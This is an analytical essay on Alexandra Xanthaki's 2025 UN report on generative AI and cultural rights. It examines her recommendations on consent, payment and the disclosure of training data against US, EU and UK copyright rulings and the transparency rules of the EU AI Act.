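# Alexandra Xanthaki's recommendations to states and AI companies on generative AI and creators

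## The report, its legal basis and its 24 recommendations

*Artificial intelligence and creativity* (A/80/278), dated 30 July 2025, is Alexandra Xanthaki's report to the United Nations General Assembly on how artificial intelligence affects the people who make and enjoy culture. Much of it concerns generative AI, systems that produce text, images, music or video on request. Developers train these systems to learn patterns from very large collections of existing works and other data, often without the agreement of the people who made the works. The report ends with 24 recommendations, 15 to governments and nine to everyone involved in developing or running AI tools. They range from the treatment of authors whose works are used in training to the design of AI for children.

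### The office and the making of the report

Xanthaki, a professor of law at Brunel University London, became the UN Special Rapporteur in the field of cultural rights in 2021. A Special Rapporteur is an independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, appoints to report on one subject. The post is unpaid and lasts at most six years. Its holder can visit countries with their governments' consent, write to governments and companies about alleged violations, and report to the Council and the General Assembly. Her recommendations are not legally binding, but a state that ignores them may still be breaking a treaty that she has interpreted correctly. Her influence depends on how well she states existing obligations and on whether legislators, judges or campaigners use her reasoning.

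The AI report grew out of an earlier one on the digitalization of cultural heritage. Xanthaki told the Council in March 2025 that digitalization brings lasting benefits only if it follows a human rights approach, according to a summary by a Geneva human rights organisation (GCHRAGD, *Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur in the Field of Cultural Rights*, 2025). For the new report she circulated a questionnaire and received 86 responses, including from governments, unions, authors' societies and individual academics. *BRAID Researchers' Response to the call for contributions* (Miltner, Moruzzi and colleagues, 2025) was submitted on behalf of a group of British researchers on responsible AI, and Xanthaki quotes the group's warning that "hype and competitive anxiety" push creators to use AI at all costs. Some respondents were more hopeful. Human Rights Myanmar's *Risks of creative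 AI in Myanmar* describes a "transformative creative potential" for the country, then discusses the dangers of AI under a repressive government.

Large parts of the report rely on these submissions, and people who answer such a call are not a random sample. None of the submissions cited in Xanthaki's footnotes comes from a major developer of generative models. Her report is good evidence of what worried creators and researchers in 2025, but much weaker evidence of how common each harm was.

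### Article 15 and the rights of authors

Xanthaki takes her legal basis from article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty that more than 170 states have joined. She draws three rights from it:

- the right of everyone to take part in cultural life (article 15(1)(a));
- the freedom to create, which states undertake to respect as "indispensable" (article 15(3));
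- the right of authors to the protection of the moral and material interests that arise from their work (article 15(1)(c)).

Many of the largest AI developers are based in the United States, whose government is best placed to regulate them. The United States signed the Covenant in 1977 but never ratified it, so article 15 does not bind it.

Xanthaki reads the second right broadly. She argues that creative freedom belongs to everyone "in all fields of human life", including the workplace and the laboratory, and she objects to societies that divide people into those who create and those who merely execute or consume. She therefore discusses schooling, translation and office work at length. She says less about a neighbouring clause, article 15(1)(b), which gives everyone a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. A developer, or a person who uses AI to make a first film, could appeal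 to that clause and to the right to take part in cultural life. Article 15 does not provide a simple ranking of these claims.

The third right is easy to confuse with copyright. It protects an author's moral interests in being credited and having the work respected, and the material interest in earning a living from it. Copyright is one legal tool for serving those interests. The UN committee that monitors the Covenant explained the difference in its General Comment No. 17 of 2005. People have human rights because they are persons, whereas states create intellectual property rights to encourage invention and investment, and the owners of those rights can license or transfer them. The committee concluded that companies can hold intellectual property but do not hold the human right.

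If a songwriter has sold all her copyrights to a record company, and the company licenses the catalogue to an AI developer, the licence may fully comply with copyright law even though the songwriter receives no payment or credit. It would still be unclear whether her rights under article 15 had been respected. This difference between copyright and article 15 explains why Xanthaki is cool towards the current lawsuits over training, which she describes as big companies fighting over who will benefit from the creative work of individuals. It also limits what she can derive from the Covenant, because General Comment No. 17 allows states to protect material interests in several ways, including one-time payments. Article 15 therefore does not by itself require a particular licensing system.

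Her drafting is inconsistent on this point. Recommendation 69(f) refers to the moral and material interests of "right holders", a term that in ordinary legal use includes companies, while 70(c) uses "human authors". A government could carry out 69(f) by strengthening the position of publishers and record labels without improving that of the people who wrote the books and songs.

### The argument for limits

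Xanthaki writes that AI tools offer "amazing support for creative solutions" and can help more people take part in cultural life. She credits recommendation algorithms with bringing some musicians a wide audience, and she praises the streaming service TV5MondePlus for using AI to promote works that viewers might otherwise miss. She approves of a project at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, that documents and revives Indigenous languages using only data that the communities agree to share.

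Xanthaki objects that large corporations interested mainly in profit control most creative AI tools, and she traces several harms to this. Companies gather works without consent. Models that learn mostly from dominant cultures reproduce the most common styles, and cheap imitations then compete with the artists whose work the models were trained on. She also worries that people who hand over the tedious parts of a craft may lose what that work teaches. An artisan gets to know tools by cleaning and caring for them, and a doctoral student learns to judge sources by searching through many of them.

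The evidence for these harms is uneven. Xanthaki cites a forecast that generative AI could put 24 per cent of music creators' revenues at risk by 2028, but it comes from the international confederation of authors' societies, which represents the people who would lose the money. She also reports that 73 per cent of creative workers in a British survey believe AI is changing the quality of work in their industries, though the figure doesn't show whether they think it is getting better or worse. On the loss of skills, she cites *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as research on "cognitive decline". The experiment measured the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays, which is not enough to establish a lasting decline.

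Xanthaki also makes the philosophical argument that purely synthetic material "is not creative", because a model can only infer the likeliest continuation of what already exists. This claim has become harder to defend as models have improved. Her legal argument does not depend on it, because the Covenant protects human authors and human participation in culture whether or not a machine can produce something original.

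Xanthaki then argues that existing rules leave a gap. She surveys international instruments on AI, cultural diversity and intellectual property, and finds that most are non-binding and that they do not mention cultural rights explicitly. Her examples include the 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI by UNESCO, the UN's culture and education agency, and the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments that UN member states adopted in 2024. Her broader statement that all AI initiatives so far have "ignored cultural rights" is too strong, since the UNESCO recommendation has a chapter on culture that deals with artists and cultural industries. Her narrower claim about explicit rights and the means of enforcing them is more convincing.

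She therefore concludes that states must act. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, but governments have the legal obligation to guarantee those rights and must set limits on what companies do. Three of her most specific ideas for such limits appear in the body of the report but not among its formal recommendations: an opt-in rule for the use of works online, a compensation fund paid for by a tax on large AI platforms, and penalties for developing tools without regard to cultural diversity.

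### The formal recommendations

Paragraph 69 contains the recommendations to governments "at the international, national and local levels". In paragraph 70, Xanthaki asks all public, private and civil stakeholders involved in the development and functioning of AI to cooperate.

| Paragraph | Subject | Addressee |
|---|---|---|
| 69(a) | Cultural rights in AI regulation | Governments |
| 69(b) | Recognition and visibility of human-made works | Governments |
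| 69(c) | Participation and consent of affected groups; traditional and Indigenous knowledge | Governments |
| 69(d) | Public funding for diverse creation, with or without AI | Governments |
| 69(e) | Authors' control over their data | Governments |
| 69(f) | Moral and material interests in works used for training | Governments |
| 69(g) | Artists' biometric data and synthetic replicas | Governments |
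| 69(h) | Human intervention; diverse development teams | Governments |
| 69(i) | Gender bias | Governments |
| 69(j) | Children's rights in AI design | Governments |
| 69(k) | Diversity in recommendation, ranking and filtering | Governments |
| 69(l) | Education and training | Governments |
| 69(m) | Research on AI and human creativity | Governments |
| 69(n) | Accountability, oversight and complaints | Governments |
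| 69(o) | Requirements for multinational companies in the cultural sector | Governments |
| 70(a) | Identification and traceability of AI-generated content | All stakeholders |
| 70(b) | Cultural rights impact assessments; staff training | All stakeholders |
| 70(c) | Fair licensing and remuneration | All stakeholders |
| 70(d) | Transparency and oversight throughout the AI life cycle | All stakeholders |
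| 70(e) | Safeguards against distortion of works | All stakeholders |
| 70(f) | Representative and fairly sourced data sets | All stakeholders |
| 70(g) | Open AI tools | All stakeholders |
| 70(h) | Access for creators in the Global South | All stakeholders |
| 70(i) | Collaboration between artists and AI experts | All stakeholders |

Neither list of recommendations is for AI companies alone, which is surprising given how much blame they receive in the report. Paragraph 70 covers companies together with ministries, universities and artists' associations. Since all of them are supposed to cooperate, it is hard to say which has failed if nothing happens. The clearest way to reach the companies is through governments, under paragraph 69(o).

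In the first recommendation, 69(a), Xanthaki asks that AI regulation "explicitly and effectively respect, protect and fulfil cultural rights". The three verbs are standard in human rights law. A state respects a right by not violating it, protects it by stopping others from violating it, and fulfils it by taking positive steps. A legislature could satisfy "explicitly" with one sentence in a preamble, but it would need enforcement to satisfy "effectively", and Xanthaki does not specify what kind.

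In 69(d), Xanthaki recommends that governments make sure cultural funding supports a diversity of expression, including work that does not rely on AI. The recommendation addresses the pressure to adopt AI that the British researchers described. Governments could still fund artists who use AI, and she proposes no minimum share for either kind of work.

Xanthaki's recommendations on women and children are narrower than her discussion of them in the body of the report. There she describes training data that underrepresent or stereotype women, pornographic deepfakes made without consent, and the likely loss of insecure creative jobs that women disproportionately hold. In recommendation 69(i), she mainly addresses the first of these, calling for inclusive data sets, the correction of discriminatory patterns, and an "intersectional" approach, which considers how gender combines with other grounds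 of disadvantage. She mentions neither deepfakes nor employment in that recommendation, though its call for safeguards of women's rights could cover deepfakes. She also worries in the body that AI toys and tools may crowd out spontaneous play and leave children with fewer challenges, but in 69(j) she calls for children's rights principles in AI design and names data exploitation and identity stereotyping as the dangers to guard against.

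In recommendation 69(l), Xanthaki calls for education that helps everyone understand AI and use it critically. She includes technology personnel because she thinks technicians with little knowledge of human rights have had sole charge of questions about bias. In 69(m), she asks governments to fund research on how AI affects human creativity. This may be one of the more useful recommendations because the evidence on skills is so thin, though it is slightly at odds with her statement that the violations are "not hypothetical".

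In recommendation 70(g), one of two items in paragraph 70 on concentration of power, Xanthaki favours open AI tools in culture and science to reduce dependence on the few companies that control the leading systems. She does not define "open", which could mean public code, model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) or training data. The choice matters to artists because once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and safeguards against imitating a singer's voice become easier to remove.

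In recommendation 70(h), Xanthaki asks for fairer access to AI infrastructure, tools and training for creators in the Global South. Brazil had argued in its submission that creators there, and creators on low incomes generally, suffer most from the disruption and have the least legal protection. Access to tools addresses only part of that complaint, because it doesn't strengthen creators' legal claims against companies that trained on their work.

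### Reception

NORRAG's *Latest Report of Special Rapporteur in the Field of Cultural Rights* (2025), a notice from a Geneva-based education policy network, announced on 29 September that Xanthaki's report was available in all UN languages and that she would present it to the General Assembly on 31 October. The Assembly's Third Committee, which handles human rights, held its dialogue with her that day, as the Permanent Mission of Azerbaijan to the United Nations' *Statement at the Third Committee* (2025) shows. In that statement, the diplomat Shahriyar Hajiyev called her concerns about cultural diversity "indeed alarming" and asked that AI develop in accordance with "the ethical norms established in societies". That standard is looser than treaty rights, and each government can interpret it for itself. He did not address any of the 24 recommendations.

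The readily available record of the session includes one sympathetic statement, but not Xanthaki's own remarks or a response from any other state. It therefore gives little indication of how the Assembly's members received the report.

There are also few signs of later use, and some show only that the text has circulated. By August 2026 the culture federation of the French union CGT had the French version, Xanthaki's *Intelligence artificielle et créativité* (2025), on its website. The UN Human Rights Office's *Call for input for EMRTD study* (2025) invited contributions to a study of AI, cultural rights and the right to development. In their submission, two digital rights organisations, APC and Derechos Digitales (2025), referred to Xanthaki when arguing that data sets dominated by Western knowledge lead models to favour dominant languages and aesthetics. She makes the same argument in A/80/278,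 but the organisations' use of her account of bias is not evidence that any government has adopted her recommendations.

Xanthaki returned to the subject in February 2026, when UNESCO published a report on the creative industries. Global Issues' *Generative AI Could Deepen Inequality, Revenue Losses in Creative Industries* (2026) reports that she called on states, international organisations and artists to ensure together that AI does not limit the right to create. She extended that right beyond professional artists to "anyone who wants to take part in artistic life". At the Human Rights Council's session the following month, she discussed the effects of nature conservation on cultural rights, according to GICJ, a Geneva human rights organisation.

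## Consent and payment for works used to train AI

Four of the formal recommendations concern people whose works, voices or faces are used to train AI. In 69(e), Xanthaki asks governments to promote "data sovereignty" in culture, so that individual and collective authors keep control over how AI systems collect, store, use and share their data. In 69(f), she asks for stronger laws to guarantee right holders' moral and material interests when developers train models on their works. Recommendation 69(g) covers artists' biometric data, such as a recorded voice or a scanned face, and synthetic replicas. In 70(c), which she addresses to everyone involved in AI, she calls for licensing that gives human authors "equitable remuneration and meaningful control".

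The recommendations don't specify which rule a legislature should adopt. A government could let developers use any work whose owner hasn't objected, support a licensing body for the rest, and plausibly claim that it had carried out 69(f) and 70(c). The word "control" in 69(e) suggests that developers should ask permission first, but Xanthaki doesn't define it, and "data" could mean the works themselves, personal information about the author, or both.

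### The opt-in model and the compensation fund

Xanthaki makes her sharper proposals in paragraph 24, in the body of the report. She writes that states must set up standard protocols for an opt-in model on the internet, under which a developer may use a work only if its owner agrees. As further solutions, she mentions harmonised technical standards or a fund that would compensate creators collectively from a tax on large AI platforms' revenues. She is firmer on opt-in than on the fund, which she draws from submissions and presents as one possibility among several. She also rejects some artists' practice of making invisible alterations to their images so that models cannot learn from them.

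Neither idea appears in the formal recommendations, and Xanthaki never explicitly calls for narrower copyright exceptions in the report. That position has to be inferred from paragraphs 20 to 22, where she criticises US developers for invoking fair use to avoid paying for billions of works, and describes the EU's opt-out as "very problematic" in practice because companies are opaque and few people know what has happened to their data. The inference is fairly safe, since an opt-in rule for commercial training is incompatible with an exception that allows such training by default.

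### One illustrator under four rules

Suppose that an illustrator has put 200 drawings on her website and a developer wants them for an image generator.

Fair use is a defence in American law, so a developer can copy works without permission and justify the copying only if it is sued. An illustrator has to find out that her drawings are in the data set and then sue. The court weighs four factors: the purpose of the use (including whether it is "transformative", meaning that it gives the material a new purpose or character), the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. She may get damages if she wins, probably after years of litigation, but she gets nothing if the developer wins. Her lawyer can't predict the outcome with much confidence.

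EU law lets an illustrator object in advance to the use of her drawings. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to works to copy them for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of material, unless the rightholder has opted out. For online works, she opts out with a machine-readable notice, such as an instruction in the website's code. A developer then needs a licence, which she can refuse or charge for. Without the opt-out, the developer may use the drawings for free. The opt-out has no effect on research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, which have their own exception for scientific research under Article 3. It also cannot remove her drawings from existing models, and it may not cover copies that a client has posted elsewhere.

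Under an opt-in rule, a developer may not use an illustrator's work unless she agrees. The developer would have to ask her or, more realistically, a collecting society that licenses the work of thousands of illustrators together and divides the fee. This rule gives her the most control, but not necessarily an income. She has very little bargaining power on her own, because a developer loses almost nothing by leaving 200 drawings out of a training set of billions.

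Under a levy, a developer can use an illustrator's drawings without permission but pays a tax, and a fund distributes the proceeds. The main attraction is that the illustrator would not have to prove that a particular model was trained on a particular drawing. Many European countries already have a similar system for private copying. They charge a levy on devices and blank media, and collecting societies pass the money on to right holders.

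As a hypothetical example, a 1 per cent levy on $50 billion in yearly revenue would raise $500 million, or $100 each for five million creators. If 50 million people qualified, each would get $10. Equal shares are cheap to administer but pay a hobbyist as much as a professional. Shares based on use would be fairer, but the fund's administrators would need to know which works the models were trained on.

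Xanthaki proposes both an opt-in rule and a levy but does not discuss how they fit together. A levy with no right to refuse would not give creators the control described in paragraph 69(e), while an opt-in rule would not address models that developers have already trained. Perhaps the most coherent reading is that opt-in would apply to future training and a fund would cover past use, but Xanthaki does not say this herself.

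### The American cases

The only US judgment Xanthaki cites is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, in which a federal judge rejected an AI developer's fair use defence in February 2025. She cites it directly after complaining about training on billions of texts, images and songs, and doesn't mention that Ross's system was not generative. Ross had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos using thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw database.

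A Third Circuit panel upheld the judgment on appeal. Writing for the panel in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that the use was not fair because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. She also noted that Ross's system "would not create any new expression". The ruling was the first by a US appeals court on AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

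Commentators disagree about how far the decision in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* reaches. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, states his view in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favour broad fair use, calls the decision a disservice to the doctrine. Copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning almost immediately in the generative AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The court's point about competition could apply to an image generator sold as a replacement for commissioned illustration. Its point about similar purpose is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which does many things that a novel does not.

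Two rulings much closer to her subject came out in June 2025, about five weeks before the date of her report. She discusses neither, although according to the UN's cover note she submitted the report late "in order to reflect the most recent information". In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training a chatbot on books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library from pirated copies. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He added that training without permission would often be unlawful, since a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals. Both judges limited their rulings to the records before them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*.

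The omission matters because *Bartz* contradicts the impression that US courts had begun to turn against developers. *Kadrey* would have been more useful to Xanthaki than *Ross*, because Judge Chhabria's argument about AI output flooding the market is close to her own worry about cheap imitations.

*Bartz* also produced the largest payment so far, a $1.5 billion settlement that a judge approved in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). It covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers had claimed 91 per cent of them. That rate is far more than $100 per person, but it is compensation for piracy. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that buys one copy of each book and scans it owes the author nothing further. The illustrator would have no comparable claim, because a developer can collect her drawings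 from an open website.

As of 5 November 2026, US courts had still not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*).

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU may get an answer sooner, because the Court of Justice of the European Union is considering its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over news articles that it said the Gemini chatbot had been trained on and had reproduced. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Court's press release of 3 November, summarises the opinion of an Advocate General, an independent adviser. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have not yet ruled.

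In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), the adviser treats the questions about training as hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on these articles. He still answers them, concluding that the text and data mining exception, as a rule, permits the free use of protected works for training. He does not think the "three-step test" in international copyright law changes this. The test allows exceptions only in special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm the right holder.

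He is stricter about what a chatbot produces. The provider may infringe a publisher's rights if the chatbot retrieves an article live and repeats its wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original, though facts alone remain free to use. If the Court follows him, anyone who wants an opt-in rule for training in the EU will have to persuade legislators to change the directive. In March 2026, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution asking for fair payment when generative AI uses protected works.

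An opt-out helps only people who can bear the consequences of using it. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about markets in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with a company like Google, and he notes that no competition authority has found that they can. Illustrators are probably even less able to do so than news publishers.

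German courts have reached different results on different facts. In Hamburg, the photographer Robert Kneschke lost his case against LAION in 2024 and his appeal in December 2025. LAION, a non-profit, had downloaded one of his pictures while compiling a data set of image links and captions. In Munich, a regional court ruled against OpenAI in November 2025 because its models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs and could reproduce them, which the text and data mining exception did not excuse. The two decisions can be reconciled because the Hamburg judges dealt with copying for analysis, while the Munich judges dealt with recognisable works that remained inside a finished model. The Munich decision was a first-instance ruling, open to appeal.

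In Britain the existing mining exception covers only non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model there in principle needs permission. The government had proposed an opt-out exception like the EU's, but this was no longer its preferred option after a ministerial statement of 18 March 2026, as Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for culture, noted in *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter to the minister. Ministers have not chosen a replacement. In *Protect creators' rights*, a petition with more than 10,000 signatures, Phelan asked for a legal duty to disclose the works used in training. The government replied in August that it would not change copyright law unless it was confident that the changes were workable and helped the creative industries, the AI sector and the wider economy. People would probably disagree about whether any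 given change met those conditions.

The main British lawsuit, which Xanthaki mentions as pending, shows the limits of a national permission rule. Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator because it could not show that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. The High Court rejected most of its remaining claims in November 2025. In the week of the appeal hearing, the law firm Pinsent Masons published an analysis titled *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

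### How much income is at stake

The economic case in Xanthaki's report depends heavily on the 24 per cent forecast for music creators' revenues in 2028. The forecast comes from a study that the authors' confederation CISAC commissioned from the consultancy PMP Strategy and published in late 2024. The consultants estimated how quickly AI-generated music and video would gain market share under current conditions, and how much of it would replace human work. The forecast depends on both projections.

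She restates the figure as creators possibly losing "nearly a quarter of their income", which is stronger than the forecast. The forecast describes revenue that is at risk but not yet lost, and an estimate of this kind doesn't include what many musicians earn from concerts and teaching. It also compares against a hypothetical 2028 without competition from AI, so total royalties could rise by then without proving the forecast wrong.

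UNESCO's February 2026 report gives the same percentage for the same group and year, so it should count as a repetition of the CISAC forecast, not as a second estimate that confirms it.

Later figures on actual income are mixed. CISAC's member societies collected almost €14 billion for creators in 2024, about 6.6 per cent more than the year before, so there was no general collapse in the first full years of generative AI. But the total doesn't show how the money is distributed, and few illustrators or translators earn much through such societies. Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge surveyed 258 published novelists in 2025, and 39 per cent said that generative AI had already reduced their income. The novelists judged the cause themselves, and those who felt threatened by AI may have been more likely to respond. The evidence suggests real losses in some occupations, but it is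 not yet enough to judge whether the 24 per cent figure is too high or too low.

### Digital replicas and buyout contracts

Copyright does little for an actor whose voice a company has cloned, since it protects recordings and scripts but not the voice itself. It generally doesn't protect a style either, so it is hard to litigate Xanthaki's troubling example of ChatGPT users turning photographs into the style of Hayao Miyazaki, an outspoken opponent of AI. In recommendation 69(g), Xanthaki partly addresses this lack of protection by asking governments to prevent the use of artists' biometric data without their consent and to "regulate" synthetic replicas.

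Paragraph 69(g) is weakest on consent. In the body of the report, Xanthaki describes performers who sign away their voice or image in a buyout, a single payment for unlimited use. Equity, the British performers' union, told her that such payments often ignore the possibility that a likeness may be used "forever and on thousands of different projects". A performer who signs has consented, so a law that followed 69(g) literally might leave the contract in force. Paragraph 51 sets a better standard by referring to informed consent, control and fair compensation, but she did not include those words in 69(g).

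Some collective agreements have gone further. Since 2023 the contract between the US actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the major studios has required consent and a reasonably specific description of the intended use before a studio makes a replica of a performer. Tennessee extended its protection of name and likeness to the voice in 2024. The British government had planned a consultation on replicas for the summer of 2026, but in October Dinenage was still asking when it would begin.

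### Objections

Copyright exceptions also serve people other than AI companies. Farida Shaheed, who held the cultural rights mandate before Xanthaki's predecessor, argued in a 2014 report on copyright policy (A/HRC/28/57) that exceptions for education, libraries, research and new creative work are part of the right to take part in culture. She also argued that states should not let contracts or technical locks override them. Xanthaki cites Shaheed's report, but only for the need to make copyright provisions effective. Miltner and colleagues were more careful in their submission, where they opposed a commercial opt-out exception in Britain and in the same paragraph stressed the importance of an exception for AI-driven research.

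Their position suggests a reply, which is to require permission for commercial training but not for research. However, companies can use research data sets commercially. LAION compiled its collection as a non-profit, and Stability AI used it to train a commercial image generator. An opt-in rule would also have to apply when a company uses material collected for research, or developers could avoid the rule by funding a research group.

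Opt-in may also strengthen companies that are already powerful, since a publisher with a million titles can negotiate and a rich developer can pay. Xanthaki describes the lawsuits as big companies fighting each other, but the defendant in *Ross* was a start-up founded by three students. It closed in 2021, citing the cost of the litigation. In the music cases she lists, large rights holders have negotiated licensing deals. Universal did so when it settled with the music generator Udio in October 2025, and Warner did so when it settled with Udio and its rival Suno a month later.

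Collective licensing is the usual answer, and it could help the illustrator if the society that represents her is well run and passes the money on. Miltner and colleagues also describe two small examples of training without unlicensed works. DatamindAudio is a marketplace where musicians help create models of their own sound and are paid, and PD12M is a set of 12.4 million captioned public-domain images. LAION's largest collection has more than five billion images. A permission rule is therefore feasible, but it would probably limit what models can do, and open-source developers would feel those limits before the largest companies did.

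Technology companies defend the existing exceptions by arguing that a generative model transforms what it learns from into something new, while copyright owners answer that the companies use their work to make competing content, according to Claims Journal's summary of the dispute. The companies' argument is serious under US law, and it succeeded in *Bartz*. It is an incomplete reply to Xanthaki, because a use can be transformative and still deprive an author of a living, which the human right protects. The companies' practical argument is harder to answer. If one country requires permission, developers can train in another, as Getty's case showed. An opt-in rule would need to cover models sold in a country as well as those trained there, and Xanthaki does not discuss how states could do that.

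## Disclosure of training data and labelling of AI-generated works

"Transparency" covers two demands. Creators want to know which works a developer used to train a model, and audiences want to know whether a model made a song or picture. A developer could meet either demand without meeting the other, for example by publishing its whole training set but leaving its output unlabelled.

In recommendation 69(f), on works used for training, Xanthaki calls for "transparency requirements". In 70(a), she asks for common standards and interoperable mechanisms for identifying and tracing AI-generated content, so that people can establish that AI made something and which system made it. Recommendation 70(d), on transparency and oversight throughout the AI life cycle, is broad enough to cover both demands.

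Three other recommendations depend partly on this information. Governments should ensure the "recognition and visibility" of human-made works where AI content is spreading (69(b)) and make sure recommendation and ranking systems let people discover diverse work (69(k)). Everyone involved in AI should guard against its use to distort works in ways that misrepresent their meaning, origin or intent (70(e)).

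None of Xanthaki's formal recommendations specifies a visible label. Developers could carry out 70(a) entirely with signals that only software can read. In paragraph 13, in the body of the report, she calls transparency about AI generation essential for both creators and audiences, but she doesn't say what form it should take.

### What a training summary tells an author

Rules on consent and payment are hard to enforce without disclosure. The illustrator with 200 drawings on her website can't check whether a developer obeyed her opt-out. Under an opt-in rule, she might never learn that someone had broken it, and a fund that pays according to use couldn't work out her share. Like Company had this problem in its case against Google, where nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. Disclosure would have solved only part of the problem. The EU's special right for press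 publishers covers the "online use" of press publications, and Szpunar also concluded that training is not such a use.

The EU's main disclosure rule is Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, such as the models behind chatbots, must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what developers must include:

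- the types of data and their approximate size, in very broad ranges (for images, the middle range runs from one million to one billion);
- the name of each large public data set and a link to it, where "large" means more than 3 per cent of all the public data of that type used in training;
- the internet domains that supplied the most scraped content, which means the top 10 per cent by volume, or for small and medium-sized companies the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower;
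- whether the developer used licensed works, its users' data or AI-generated data.

Developers don't have to list individual works. For licensed material, they need only say that they have licences and whether these cover text, images, audio or video. They can describe other private data sets in general terms unless the data sets' names are already public, and the exact mix of sources stays secret.

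An illustrator would need luck to find her drawings through the summary. If it names a public data set such as LAION's, she can search that data set, although the developer may have used only part of it. If a crawler took the drawings directly from her website, the domain might be too small to be listed. Even if it is listed, she learns only that the developer took something from her site, not which drawings. If she posted her work on a large platform, she learns almost nothing from the platform's name.

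The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer right holders who ask about domains missing from the list. Its AI Office, which enforces these rules, will not check whether a developer used a particular work. The summary is therefore more useful to a publisher with a large website than to an individual author.

### Compliance and enforcement

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while developers of older ones have until August 2027. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for published summaries in January 2026 and found only four, plus a similar document from Microsoft. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

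They scored the five documents on up to 242 points. Apertus, a family of Swiss models, came first with 93 per cent for transparency, and Microsoft's document came last with 33 per cent. The scores measure how well a developer filled in the form, not whether an author can find a work. Bria AI got an A for usefulness, although it had little to disclose because it reported training only on licensed data.

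That search took place before enforcement began, so developers may have published more summaries since. From 2 August 2026 the AI Office could impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The European Commission also announced a complaint tool in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An illustrator could try it if a developer under the AI Office's supervision has published no summary.

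Copyright may not be the AI Office's first priority. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the office's regulation and compliance team had 34 people in July. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that the office should focus on the most capable models and suggested starting with cyber risks.

Xanthaki repeats a concern from several submissions that the draft code of practice for general-purpose models would weaken the Act. The code is a voluntary guide to compliance, and the final version was published almost three weeks before her report. It can't remove the duty to publish a summary of training data, which is in the Act itself and binds Meta even though Meta refused to sign the code. The criticism would have applied better to the template for the summary, in which the Commission chose not to require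 companies to identify works. But the Commission was following the Act's preamble, which describes the summary as "generally comprehensive" and not "technically detailed". Creators who want a list of works will probably need a change in the law.

### Secrecy and scale

Developers have a reason to keep their training data secret. How they select, filter and proportion the data accounts for much of the difference between models, and competitors could copy these choices if they were fully disclosed. The European Commission accepted this argument and requires little detail about licensed data, reasoning that the right holders are parties to the deal and already know about it. But when a record company licenses a songwriter's catalogue to a developer, the songwriter may not be a party to the deal or know about it.

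Some right holders would prefer a presumption of use, under which a court assumes that a developer trained on a work unless the developer proves otherwise. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) counts such a presumption among the major barriers to AI development. He also points out that copyright still applies to a model's output, so training is not necessarily the best stage at which to protect creators. This is a reasonable answer to a publisher whose articles a chatbot repeats, but copyright in outputs doesn't help an illustrator who loses commissions to generated pictures that copy none of her drawings.

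The number of works is a weaker objection. LAION's largest collection is a published list of links, so a developer can record where it found each image. Recording who owns the images is much harder, because there is no complete register of copyright and the same drawing may appear on fifty websites without the artist's name. But an illustrator wouldn't need to read five billion entries if the developer let her submit a drawing or a web address and told her whether it was in the training data, without revealing the rest. The search would miss some altered copies, and developers may lack adequate records for older models, but it would still help an individual more than the EU template does. Miltner and colleagues also favour mandatory disclosure of the sources of training data, though they don't propose this system.

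### Synthetic and partly synthetic works

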